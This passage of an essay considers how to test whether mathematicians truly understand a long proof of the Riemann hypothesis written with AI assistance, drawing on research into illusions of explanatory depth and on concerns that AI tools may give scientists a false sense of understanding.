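Formal mathematics could be an exception, because Lean can check the answers. Researchers could split number theorists into two groups and give both the same time to study the Riemann proof, with one group reading an account built around named lemmas and the other a plain transcription of the code. Both groups would then say which steps still work for a different family of functions, and Lean could confirm the steps they proved. This would also test understanding in de Regt and Dieks's sense, since the mathematicians would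 have to recognise consequences of the method without repeating the whole calculation.

### Illusions of understanding

Such a test would be useful because people often misjudge what they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain in detail how the devices work. After trying, most lowered their ratings.

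The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could cause similar illusions throughout science. Scientists might think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a model predicts it well or explains it fluently. They might believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They might also treat the tools as neutral, although the training data and the designers' choices reflect particular people's priorities. Messeri and Crockett also fear that a field that relies on the same few tools will lose the variety of methods and opinions that helps it notice mistakes. They base their argument on earlier research into how people think, not on an experiment with scientists who use AI, so it does not show how common these illusions are.

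The Riemann proof could easily produce the illusion of depth. A mathematician who has read Rubinstein's 15 steps, or a fluent account of 1,000 pages that an AI helped to write, may feel that the theorem makes sense. That feeling will be misleading if the account mainly covers the well-understood steps after the hard estimate. A reader could test it with Rozenblit and Keil's method, by putting the document away and trying to explain why the theta tower keeps the prime sums so small.
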